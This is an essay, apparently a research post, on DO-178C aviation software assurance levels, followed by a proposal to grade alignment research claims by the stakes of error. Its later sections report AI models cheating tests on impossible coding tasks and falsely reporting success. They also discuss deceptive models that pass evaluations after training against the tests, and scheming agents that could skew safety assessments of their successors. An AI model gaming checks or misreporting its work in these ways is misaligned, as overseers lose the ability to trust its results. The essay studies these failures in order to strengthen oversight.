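That is 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers running side by side would still need 525 years. If the program failed and the developer corrected it, the corrected version would strictly be a new program, so the count would start again. The test inputs would also have to resemble those of real flights, including the rare combinations of broken sensors and bad weather that are most likely to cause failures.

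In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for a way to demonstrate very low failure rates without an impractical amount of testing, and found none. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as developers fix errors, still need far too much testing. Running several separately written programs together would help if they failed independently, but Knight and Leveson had already found a case where they didn't, and experiments couldn't confirm independence at such low failure rates.

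Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that if a tester starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…"* that the 10⁻⁹ requirement had prompted the original paper.

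Years of airline service don't provide enough hours. By 2015 the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights. At two hours each, that is 124 million hours, less than 3% of the required total. Even if no failures had occurred in that time, we could conclude with 99% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a bound 37 times the target.

Other industries have tried attaching failure rates to their levels. Graydon notes in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that the general industrial standard IEC 61508 associates its highest level with 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, that standard highly recommends statistical testing at the highest level but also describes how difficult it is to demonstrate such rates that way. DO-178C avoids this problem because it attaches no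 failure rates to its levels, but that also means there is no figure to check the levels against.

### The chance that a program has no faults

In 2006, John Rushby criticized judging software by how hard its developers tried, but he later proposed a reason why it might work. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), he notes that a correct program never fails. Assurance might therefore be worth having because it raises the probability that the program has no faults, rather than because it lowers the failure rate.

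Let p be the probability that the program is free of faults, and q the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have a fault. The probability of n flights without a failure is then:

P = p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

The table assumes that p is 99% and that a faulty program would fail once in 100,000 flights.

| Flights | Chance that a faulty program survives | Overall chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
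| 1,000 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 99.0% |
| 100,000,000 | Practically zero | 99.0% |

The overall chance never falls below 99%, because the first term of the formula doesn't depend on the number of flights. If engineers could justify 99% confidence that a program had no faults, they could expect a whole fleet to retire without a software failure. No feasible amount of testing could support that prediction by itself.

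Passengers would still want some protection in case the program belonged to the unlucky 1%. Rushby argues that flight experience provides it. He calculates that when p is above 90%, a record of failure-free flights supports a useful prediction about roughly ten times as many future flights. A thousand test flights are therefore enough to begin service with a few aircraft. If those aircraft fly for six months without a failure, their flights support the next six months with a larger fleet, and each further period without failures supports the next. Rushby contends that this is the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in commercial aviation.

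Rushby's account is a good explanation of how certification *could* work. However, p is a subjective probability: it measures how strongly someone believes the program is correct, and no data connect it to the software levels. Level A might raise p from 95% to 99%, or only from 98.9% to 99%. Holloway and Graydon treat the difference between Levels A and B as a matter of confidence, which fits Rushby's account, but they don't say how much confidence the additional work adds.

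The formula also doesn't show that Level A software has a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. In the example, the program will probably never fail, but its average chance of failure is (1 − p) × q, or one in 10 million per flight, which is 100 times higher than one in a billion. "No faults" here means that the software doesn't depart from the system requirements, so the 737 MAX's MCAS code could count as faultless.

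### The service record

Defenders of DO-178C usually cite its safety record first. Rushby wrote that modern airliners are extraordinarily safe and that no serious incident had been traced to faulty software. He added that some incidents had been traced to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software, and that such requirements are outside DO-178C's scope. Several incidents show how important that distinction is.

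On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth suddenly pitched up, gained about 3,000 feet and lost so much speed that the stall warning went off. The crew disconnected the autopilot, regained control and returned to Perth. A 2007 report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the cause to the unit that supplied the aircraft's speed and acceleration. One of the unit's accelerometers had failed in 2001, and the software was supposed to ignore it. When a second accelerometer failed in 2005, a software error let readings from the first back into the calculation.

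The ATSB noted that the makers had tested the software against its requirements, but that the requirements for testing hadn't included this sequence of failures. So one could blame either the software or the requirements. Most people would call it a software error, and as an immediate remedy the FAA ordered operators to install an earlier version.

The Airbus A330 upset of 7 October 2008 is easier to classify. On a Qantas flight from Singapore to Perth, one of three data units began sending brief false readings, including of the angle of attack. The flight control computers normally ignored such a spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but if a second spike arrived just as that period ended, the false value could get through. The computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people, 12 of them seriously. In its final report of 2011, the ATSB attributed the upset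 to a limitation in the design of the algorithm combined with the faulty data unit. The software followed a design that couldn't handle this pattern of spikes, so the accident doesn't contradict Rushby's statement.

The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The injuries fit the hazardous class, whose target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the design appears to have met its target. But a single event is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval is about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the true rate could be far below the target or twice as high.

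The largest recent case involves the A320. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots and diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day covering one version of the computer that moves the elevators and ailerons. About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, which for most meant reinstalling the previous software version.

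Airbus's assessment was preliminary, and EASA called a computer malfunction only a possible contributing factor in the JetBlue event. If the explanation is right, radiation disturbed the hardware in a way the software should have tolerated. Reverting to the older program was an acceptable remedy, so the update had presumably made the aircraft more vulnerable. The case therefore matters more for DO-178C than a random hardware fault would. EASA warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure, so developers of this kind of software have to meet the Level A objectives.

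None of these three events killed anyone, and in each case the industry changed the software or its design afterwards. Bishop, a specialist in software reliability, argues that any estimate of safety should account for both the possibility that something outside the software prevents a failure from becoming an accident and the correction of faults once failures reveal them. Suppose a program has ten faults, each of which causes one failure before someone corrects it, and one failure in 100 leads to an accident. The expected number of accidents is then 0.1 over the life of the fleet, however long it flies. On this view, ordinary good software with attentive operators could have a safety record similar to that of nearly perfect software.

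The safety record of aircraft software is hard to use as evidence for the levels, because aircraft with Level A software also have redundant computers, trained pilots and mechanics who report odd behaviour, and the companies that write flight control software have usually done so for decades. Some of the record also predates the five levels, since the A320 entered service in 1988, four years before revision B introduced them.

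A proper comparison would need many similar programs, some built to Level A and others to Level B. Suppose Level B left a dangerous fault in one program out of 100, and Level A in one out of 200. Researchers would need about 4,700 programs at each level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions. They would also need a reliable way to find every dangerous fault. Even if Level A halves the number of dangerous faults, which would be well worth paying for, researchers may never be able to tell from airline service.

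### The comparison of Level A and Level B code

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a 2003 article in the American defence journal CrossTalk by Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ. He reported on static analysis, the examination of code without running it, for the UK Ministry of Defence. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and included flight controls, engine controls and warning systems. Analysts found no discernible difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B code, and they found surprising amounts of dead code at both levels.

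German concluded that even the most extensive testing doesn't remove the anomalies that static analysis finds. Since MC/DC is the most expensive requirement that Level A adds to Level B, his result seemed to show that developers were paying a lot for little benefit.

The article doesn't give separate figures for the two levels. Its table sorts the anomalies by programming language:

| Language | Anomalies per thousand lines |
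|---|---|
| C, worst program | 500 |
| C, average | 26–167 |
| Ada, average | 25 |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for rigorous analysis | 4 |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. German also estimated that a typical military aircraft has about 500,000 lines of safety-critical software. If all of it had the average anomaly rate for Ada, it would contain 12,500 anomalies, about 125 of them with safety implications.

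Dewi Daniels, who had led one of the teams doing the analysis, said the data couldn't support German's conclusion about DO-178B. The code came from the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport, and two British firms analysed it in about 1996. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, Daniels (2019) wrote that most of the software had not yet been through the DO-178B verification process when the teams examined it. The anomaly counts also covered everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents.

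Daniels had first made a stronger claim, that the analysis took place before the code had been tested. Chapman (2019), who had also worked on the aircraft's software, asked whether he meant all of the code. Daniels replied that some programs might have completed verification, but not the majority.

This objection is serious because the levels differ mostly in how thoroughly people verify the software, so there is little reason to expect the software to differ before they have verified it. If most of the Level A programs hadn't yet been tested to MC/DC, the comparison doesn't show whether MC/DC finds errors.

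Daniels was writing from memory more than 20 years later, and he said he had tried to contact German but got no reply. But he had first-hand knowledge, and the article contains nothing that answers him. It doesn't report how many programs there were at each level, how far their verification had progressed, or how large a difference the analysts could have detected. Anomaly rates varied between programs from 4 to 500 per thousand lines, so the effect of the level would have to be very large to stand out.

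Daniels had analysed the worst C program himself. A supplier with no experience of safety-critical software had hired a single contractor to write it, and the design didn't match the requirements or the code. A reviewer in the certification process rejected the program, and another vendor supplied a replacement. The rejection is some evidence that certification keeps bad software off aircraft, although a program with one anomaly for every two lines would probably have failed any competent review.

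The C-130J data therefore don't show whether Level A is better than Level B. Martyn Thomas, the Praxis engineer who had doubted in 2005 that a good process gives confidence in safety, wrote in the same discussion that German's article had misled him.

### What the drafters agreed on

If the results of the levels are so hard to measure, one might hope to find good reasons for them in the standard. Holloway and Graydon looked for these when they reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C. They finished with six observations about whether that argument is adequate:

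1. It depends on a separate safety process, which they think some critics of DO-178C haven't noticed. They also question whether the two processes can stay separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.
2. It depends on good system requirements, so DO-178C alone would not serve software developers who write their own.
3. It depends on the integrity of the records. DO-178C expects records to be complete, for example, but no objective directly requires the developer to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete.
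4. The reasons for many objectives are difficult, and perhaps often impossible, to discover afterwards.
5. Whether the evidence is adequate depends on the particular project.
6. An alternative set of objectives, based entirely on explicit argument, seems feasible.

The fourth observation matters most for the levels. While revising the standard, the committee tried to write a comprehensive rationale for it. Holloway and Graydon report that members broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were needed, but agreed little on the specific reasons for them and even less on why each belonged at a particular level.

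An objective can be useful even if experts disagree about why. One engineer may value a review because it finds errors, and another because it makes the author more careful. Deciding the level at which an objective should start to apply is harder, because it requires some idea of how much the objective reduces the risk and whether that is worth the cost. Without an agreed reason, the committee had no clear way to decide whether decision coverage should start at Level B or Level C. The lack of agreed reasons also makes the standard hard to change, since nobody can say exactly what would be lost by moving an objective down a level.

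Holloway and Graydon didn't guess at the missing reasons because they thought every reader would find something to dispute, and the project would almost certainly fail at its first outside review. They suggest that the missing reasons may also help explain why applicants find that assessors differ so much. An assessor who doesn't know what an objective is for has to decide alone how much evidence is enough.

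In their fifth observation, Holloway and Graydon ask a related question: if three objectives are enough at Level D to show that the high-level requirements are faithful to the system requirements, why does Level C add three more and Level B another? The answer depends on how much confidence the project needs and what its records contain, and no one can judge either from the standard alone. They therefore see some wisdom in the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

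### What a lower level gives up

Rushby approaches the same puzzle through logic. An argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and there is good reason to believe the premises. If the argument for Level A software is sound, how can the argument for Level D also be sound when Level D removes much of the supporting evidence?

He considers three things that a developer could give up:

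| What the developer gives up | What happens to the argument | Rushby's view |
|---|---|---|
| A claim on which the conclusion depends | The conclusion no longer follows | Reject |
| Some of the evidence for a claim | The conclusion still follows, but there is less reason to believe a premise | Accept |
| An intermediate stage | A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion in a larger step | Accept |

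A developer could also keep the same evidence and weaken the claim, for example by saying that the requirements are *mostly* consistent. Rushby rejects this option because a weaker claim may only suggest the conclusion instead of implying it, and he knows of no rigorous way to judge the size of that gap.

DO-178C seems to use more than one of these methods. The step from Level C to Level D removes an intermediate stage, the low-level requirements. The step from Level A to Level B mostly reduces the evidence by dropping many of the independent checks.

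The step from B to C is harder to defend. Level C drops the claims that the requirements and the architecture are compatible with the target computer, which Holloway and Graydon place in the main argument for Level B. If the conclusion depends on those claims, Level C has the defect that Rushby rejects. Level C tests might fill the gap, since they must still show that the program works on the target computer, but DO-178C doesn't explain the omission in this way.

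When a standard reduces the evidence it requires, Rushby recommends spreading the reduction evenly. Suppose an argument rests on ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Weakening the evidence for one claim until it is 50% likely lowers that chance to 46%, while weakening the evidence for all ten until each is 95% likely lowers it to 60%.

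However, the first case removes 49 percentage points from one claim, while the second removes only 40 in total. If a developer took all 40 points from a single claim, the overall chance would be 54%, so spreading the reduction helps less than it first appears. It may not help at all if some claims matter more than others. Rushby calls such estimates crude and leaves the relative importance of claims to future research.

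The same kind of calculation can show how one extra objective might reduce errors. At Levels A and B, reviewers have to check that the low-level requirements are verifiable. *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) presents a small probabilistic model in which vague specifications lead to bad tests. Without a check on the specification, an incorrect program passed its tests 33% of the time. When the specification had to pass the check before testing began, the figure fell to 13%. Among programs that passed, the share with errors fell from 0.51% to 0.15%.

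Rushby says he made up the input probabilities, so the model is no evidence that the objective has this effect in real projects. The model does suggest a purpose for the objective that engineers could test. They could record how often projects with vague requirements accept wrong test results, then compare the savings with the cost of the review.

Rushby also found that soundness and strong evidence don't fully explain why one argument is more convincing than another. Level C seems stronger than Level D even where both require equally good evidence for the claims they share. He suspects the difference is in how well an argument withstands challenges. If asked how a high-level requirement became code, a Level C developer can show the low-level requirements, while a Level D developer may have none.

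### The National Research Council's criticism

*Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, criticised certification schemes that rely on the development process instead of direct evidence about the product. The committee accepted that avionics software seemed to have done well compared with software in other fields, such as medical devices. But it pointed out that this didn't show that any or all of the processes in DO-178B were necessary or worth their cost.

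The committee wanted developers to state explicitly which properties a system must have and to support those claims with a "dependability case" that outsiders could examine. Testing and a good process would still contribute evidence, but completing a prescribed list of activities would not be enough. Thomas was one of the report's editors, and the proposal resembles what he and Holloway had urged the DO-178C committee to do two years earlier.

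The criticism of the service record is fair, but supporters of the proposed replacement had no comparable record showing that dependability cases produce safer software. In one prominent British example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss found, as Rushby recounts, that safety cases had often become compliance exercises that provided only "paper safety".

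Rushby favours explicit arguments, but he also makes the best case for the existing standards. He says that they seem to work, and that one reason may be the intense scrutiny they receive in committee. Many experts from competing companies and several regulators argued over DO-178C for more than six years. A safety argument written for one product may have only a few readers, and the people who write it will tend to notice the evidence that supports their own conclusion.

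His compromise is to rewrite the standards themselves as assurance cases, first by reconstructing the existing arguments and then by stating the reasons for each revision. Developers could reuse arguments that many people had already challenged, and regulators could see what a proposed change would affect. For DO-178C, a committee would first have to agree on why each objective starts at its present level, which the last committee couldn't do.

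## Whether alignment research claims can be graded by the stakes of error

Aviation authorities ask for more evidence about software when its failure would do more harm. Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have argued about whether scientists should treat their own findings the same way. Rudner (1953) made the best-known case that they should in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept a batch of belt buckles. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

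### How sure to be

Rudner gave no formula, but a comparison of average gains produces one. Suppose that relying on a claim gains B if the claim is true and loses L if it is false, and that doing without it gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the average gain from relying on it is:

p × B − (1 − p) × L

This is more than zero only when:

p > L / (L + B)

| Loss compared with benefit (L/B) | Probability required |
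|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

Equivalently, the odds that the claim is true must be greater than L to B. If those odds are 85 to 1, the claim can support a decision in which the loss from a mistake is less than 85 times the benefit.

If the harm from acting on a false claim is a million times the benefit of acting on a true one, the claim must be at least 99.9999% likely to be true to justify acting on it. Research on AI systems can't justify that much confidence in a single finding, for much the same reason that testing can't show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Aviation regulations don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It makes sense to apply the same rule to alignment research, so that no decision that could end in catastrophe depends on a single claim, however good the research behind it.

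### Jeffrey's objection and Douglas's answer

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine. A sample contains no active virus, which makes it probable that the whole batch is safe. That probability might be high enough to justify inoculating a pet monkey but not a child, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" how the vaccine will be used. Applying the strictest standard to every use wouldn't help, because the vet would have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

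Rudner had expected this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. But he admitted that his own view had serious difficulties, since nobody had a satisfactory theory for assigning such probabilities, and physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation.

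The philosopher Douglas (2000) gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argued that scientists take risks of error long before they report a result, and that the people who use it never see most of those risks. She examined a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists evaluated the same rat liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990, assembled by a contractor for the paper industry, used a majority vote to settle the slides they couldn't agree on.

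If pathologists examining liver slides from a dioxin study treat every borderline growth as harmless, dioxin looks safer, which may lead to lax regulation. If they treat every borderline growth as cancer, industry may have to pay for unnecessary controls. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally reduce the problem, but the livers also showed signs of poisoning at higher doses, so the pathologists could recognize the high-dose slides. A regulator who received only a final probability wouldn't know how the pathologists had handled the borderline cases. Researchers who decide which of an AI system's transcripts count as deception face similar choices.

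Jeffrey's example is a good reason to grade a claim together with the decision that depends on it, since the same finding can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Aviation already does something similar, since the same kind of equipment can have different levels on different aircraft. Douglas's example shows why a stated probability isn't enough for the more serious decisions. Someone has to be able to examine the data and choices behind it.

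A claim tier applies this kind of grade to research, based on the worst credible result of relying on a claim if it is false. Tier 1 covers the gravest results, and no safety decision depends on a Tier 4 claim.

### Why grade research at all

Tiers are useful mainly when people can't check every result thoroughly, and AI systems are making such checking less realistic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, AI agents worked on ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception. The agents devised training methods and data to reduce each failure while largely preserving the model's general ability.

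The best of these methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had a single attempt of up to eight hours to devise one. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. Eight hours is short for this kind of work, so the humans might have done better with more time. Even so, a developer can run as many agents as it can pay for, but it can't hire experienced reviewers at the same rate.

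Reviewers are already short of time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that submissions to AI conferences have grown exponentially, so more papers go to reviewers who are inexperienced or don't know the subject. Generating another paper automatically takes little effort.

Some researchers want AI systems to take over much of alignment research because they doubt that people can do enough of it in time. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith treated the difficulty of evaluating the output as one of the main obstacles to this plan, especially for conceptual work that no experiment can settle.

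Probably only a small share of alignment results affect a dangerous decision, though nobody seems to have counted. Many compare training methods on small models or suggest ideas for later work. A few support decisions to release a model, give it access to the internet or remove a safeguard.

Suppose that agents produce 1,000 results and 10% of them are false. An error in 20 of the results would cost 1,000 units, and an error in any other would cost one. The developer has time to check 50 results, and a check catches 80% of errors. If it picks the 50 at random, it will on average check one of the dangerous ones, and the expected loss it avoids is:

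0.1 × 0.8 × (1 × 1,000 + 49 × 1) = about 84 units

If the developer checks all 20 dangerous results first, it avoids 0.1 × 0.8 × (20 × 1,000 + 30 × 1), or about 1,602 units, for the same amount of work. These numbers are invented, but the advantage will be large whenever a few results carry most of the risk. The advantage also depends on recognising those results. If the developer mistakes half of the dangerous results for harmless ones and doesn't check them, the benefit drops to about 803 units, and one of the ten unchecked results will probably be false.

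### Who decides how bad an error would be

Aviation engineers classify a software failure by how dangerous it would be, regardless of how well the software is written. A landing-gear horn that fails to sound is equally dangerous whether the code is good or bad. An AI developer could similarly start from its own decisions. For each one, it would ask what could happen if a supporting claim were false, whether anyone would notice, and whether people could still reverse the decision, all without needing to know whether the claim was true.

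The difficulty is that the answers depend on what the AI system can do and what it might try to do, and alignment researchers study those questions too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), describes how this could go wrong. It sketches a programme, based partly on Carlsmith's, in which each generation of AI agents helps to produce an "overall safety assessment" of the next. This assessment estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

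If a developer assesses one generation of agents too optimistically, it will trust them to help assess the next. This mistake makes later mistakes more likely and makes them look less serious than they are. It would be like letting a flight computer help decide how its own failure would affect the aircraft.

Aviation can also correct a bad classification after an incident. The industry learned about the flaw in the A330's handling of false readings from an accident that everyone survived. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks feedback of this kind, because the first clear sign of a mistake might come after someone has deployed a misaligned system. Their argument is a good one for the more capable systems they have in mind, but it may be too pessimistic about today's systems, whose failures are often visible and limited.

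### What there is to check a claim against

DO-178C lets a reviewer compare code with a written requirement. The Anthropic Fellows study had something close to this, since each failure came with benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence than a good score on the original benchmarks, because a method that only exploited their quirks would probably have failed the other tests.

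Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents' research ability without a benchmark. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, more credit for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the human papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

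The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents understood the questions and proposed approaches like those of the original authors, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as substantial findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the credit unspent. When the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, they saw nearly all of the same problems.

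There were only two papers, and the graders, who knew that an AI system had written them, may have preferred their own approach. Still, the contrast with the Fellows study is informative because the agents did well when they had a number to improve and badly when they had to judge what would count as an answer.

Checkers can therefore confirm part of almost any claim, such as that the code ran the experiment the paper describes, that the data support the reported figures, and that the sample was large enough. DO-178C's objectives about accuracy, consistency and traceability would carry over to this work fairly easily. But no such check will show that a benchmark for deception measures deception in the situations that matter. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", one with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In the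 landing-gear example, the equivalent question is whether 500 feet was the right height, which DO-178C leaves to the system engineers.

### A fixed version and someone who can refuse it

A DO-178C approval covers a particular version of a program, and the developer has to assess the effect of any change. Papers about language models often draw conclusions about "models" in general, and developers may retrain or replace a model soon after publication. A claim about the original model may still be true of the new one, but someone has to show that it is.

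This condition is the easiest to meet. Researchers could specify the exact model, settings and safeguards they tested, and the claim's tier could lapse when any of these changes. Developers already track model versions, and DO-178C's configuration management objectives don't depend on the kind of technology. This would be somewhat less convenient for researchers, because a claim about one version is less useful than a claim about all of them.

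An authority that can refuse approval is harder to provide. An airliner can't carry passengers until the regulator approves it, but a developer can rely on an alignment result that no outsider has accepted. Peer reviewers can only refuse to publish it, and their decisions are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues note that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

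Even a formal evaluation can be weak if the developer chooses the evaluator. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) used documents and interviews with 18 experts to compare DO-178C with Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security. Under Common Criteria, vendors can choose which private laboratory evaluates their product. Critics say this leads some vendors to pick laboratories that are cheaper, faster or less thorough. Under both standards, another body oversees the evaluators, and alignment research would need one too. A developer's internal safety team could take on part of this role, but only if it can stop a release.

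### Reusing a result at higher stakes

An error in a finding can become more dangerous when the finding is put to a new use. Suppose a researcher compares two training methods and finds that one produces fewer deceptive answers on a benchmark. Little depends on the result, so a colleague checks it quickly. A year later, someone cites the paper as evidence that a new model is honest enough to work without a monitor. If L/B has risen from 1 to 1,000, the required probability has risen from 50% to 99.9%, but the evidence is the same.

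Under DO-178C, a developer who wants to use existing software at a higher assurance level must supply the evidence that the lower level didn't require. A similar rule for research would give a claim the tier of the most serious decision that relies on it, and anyone citing the claim in a safety argument would have to do the missing checks first. This would be a nuisance, since the original researchers may have moved on or thrown away the data, but it would encourage researchers to keep better records of Tier 4 work in case someone needs it later.

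The problem is worse when a safety argument combines many small results. Suppose five studies support the same conclusion and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Now suppose all five use the same benchmark, and half of each study's risk comes from a 5% chance that the benchmark doesn't measure what it should. The chance that all five are wrong is then about 5%, roughly 5,000 times as high.

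Each of the five papers could pass its own review, because the mistake is in treating them as independent evidence. Bowkis and colleagues expect this mistake to become harder to spot as AI agents add more studies to each assessment. Grading claims one at a time won't reveal it, so the safety argument that combines them needs its own tier. The natural model is aviation's common mode analysis, which looks for shared causes of failure.

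### When AI systems check AI research

The obvious way to check more research is to have AI systems review it. At Levels A and B, DO-178C would require the reviewer and the author to be different people, and it isn't clear how that applies to two copies of one model, which have the same weights and learned from the same data. Even models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text and picked up the same mistaken ideas.

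The effect of sharing errors is easy to calculate. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a fraction q of errors, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss an error is:

q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are uncorrelated, together they miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%, so the second reviewer catches less than half of the errors the first one left, instead of nine-tenths. Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately by different people failed together far more often than independence would predict.

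Kirgis and colleagues required their agents to send drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. This is encouraging, because the reviewers didn't share the agents' blind spots, or at least not the important ones. The process failed afterwards, when the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing with the same research. A reviewer with the power to stop the project might have done more good than a cleverer one. However, the papers had obvious faults, so the experiment can't show how AI reviewers would deal with a subtle error that looks right to most models.

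Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones, partly because some will be mistakes that no human would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being evaluated. A more general reason is that developers train models to produce work that people approve of, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and tends to leave the ones they miss.

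Rushby discusses a way to measure the damage this does. Evidence E supports a claim C when E is much more likely if C is true than if it is false. One measure of its weight, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

(P(E given C) − P(E given not C)) / (P(E given C) + P(E given not C))

The weight is 0 for worthless evidence and close to 1 for strong evidence. Suppose an honest model passes a test 95% of the time and a deceptive one passes 10% of the time, which gives a weight of 0.81. If the odds that the model is honest were 9 to 1 before the test, a pass raises them to about 85 to 1. Now suppose the developer has trained against the test until a deceptive model passes 80% of the time. The weight falls to 0.09, and a pass raises the odds only to about 11 to 1. The score on the report is the same in both cases, but in the second it cannot support a decision with an L/B of 85.

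Current models already shape results to pass checks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own findings on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A checker can make this harder by keeping some tests secret, as the Fellows study did with its extra benchmark. But a secret test becomes less useful each time the author learns the result and tries again, so claims at a high tier would need a record of every attempt, including the failed ones.

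### Neural networks at Levels D and C

Aviation has a similar problem because manufacturers want to use neural networks on aircraft. As with language models, nobody can trace a network's learned weights to requirements. Structural coverage doesn't help much either, because every input passes through the same simple arithmetic. In one experiment, a single random input exercised all of a network's code.

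*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) shows how a network could satisfy every objective at Level D. The developer trains the network before the software process starts, then treats the finished network as the low-level requirements, from which programmers can write code directly. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so the objectives that a network can't meet don't apply. The network must also stop learning before it goes into service.

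In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tried to reach Level C with a system that reads airport signs from a camera and can warn the crew or brake the aircraft. They examined 23 objectives that Level C adds, some of them from DO-178C's supplement on model-based development. They left out work that they thought neural networks don't make harder, such as planning and source code.

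| How they met the objective | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 14 | Peer review of requirements; tests of the network's accuracy |
| By testing the network model instead of the final executable code | 4 | Compliance with low-level requirements; robustness |
| By architectural mitigation | 5 | Tracing low-level requirements; statement coverage |

The researchers give the count as five, but their detailed analysis assigns only four objectives to the architecture. Two are in the table, and the other two are identifying derived low-level requirements and covering the low-level requirements with tests. All four would help to show that a program does nothing beyond its requirements. The researchers could test whether the network recognised signs, but they couldn't show that it contained no unwanted behaviour. Alignment researchers have the same difficulty, and for them unwanted behaviour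 is the main concern.

To make up for the missing evidence, the researchers used two networks with different designs. Different people built them in different programming languages and trained them on pictures from different flight simulators. A monitor blocks the output if the networks identify different signs or if their estimates of the sign's position differ too much. They argued that with this arrangement each network needs only Level D while the whole system reaches Level C.

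The argument depends on the two networks making different mistakes. The researchers worked hard to keep them different, but they reported how closely the networks agreed about a sign's position, not how often both misread the same sign. They also set the monitor's limit to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, so the networks' outlines of a sign can pass when they share only 32% of their combined area. An aviation authority would probably want to know how many dangerous errors get through at that setting. The researchers did the compliance analysis themselves, and they left for later the version that steers an aircraft by itself, which would be Level A or B.

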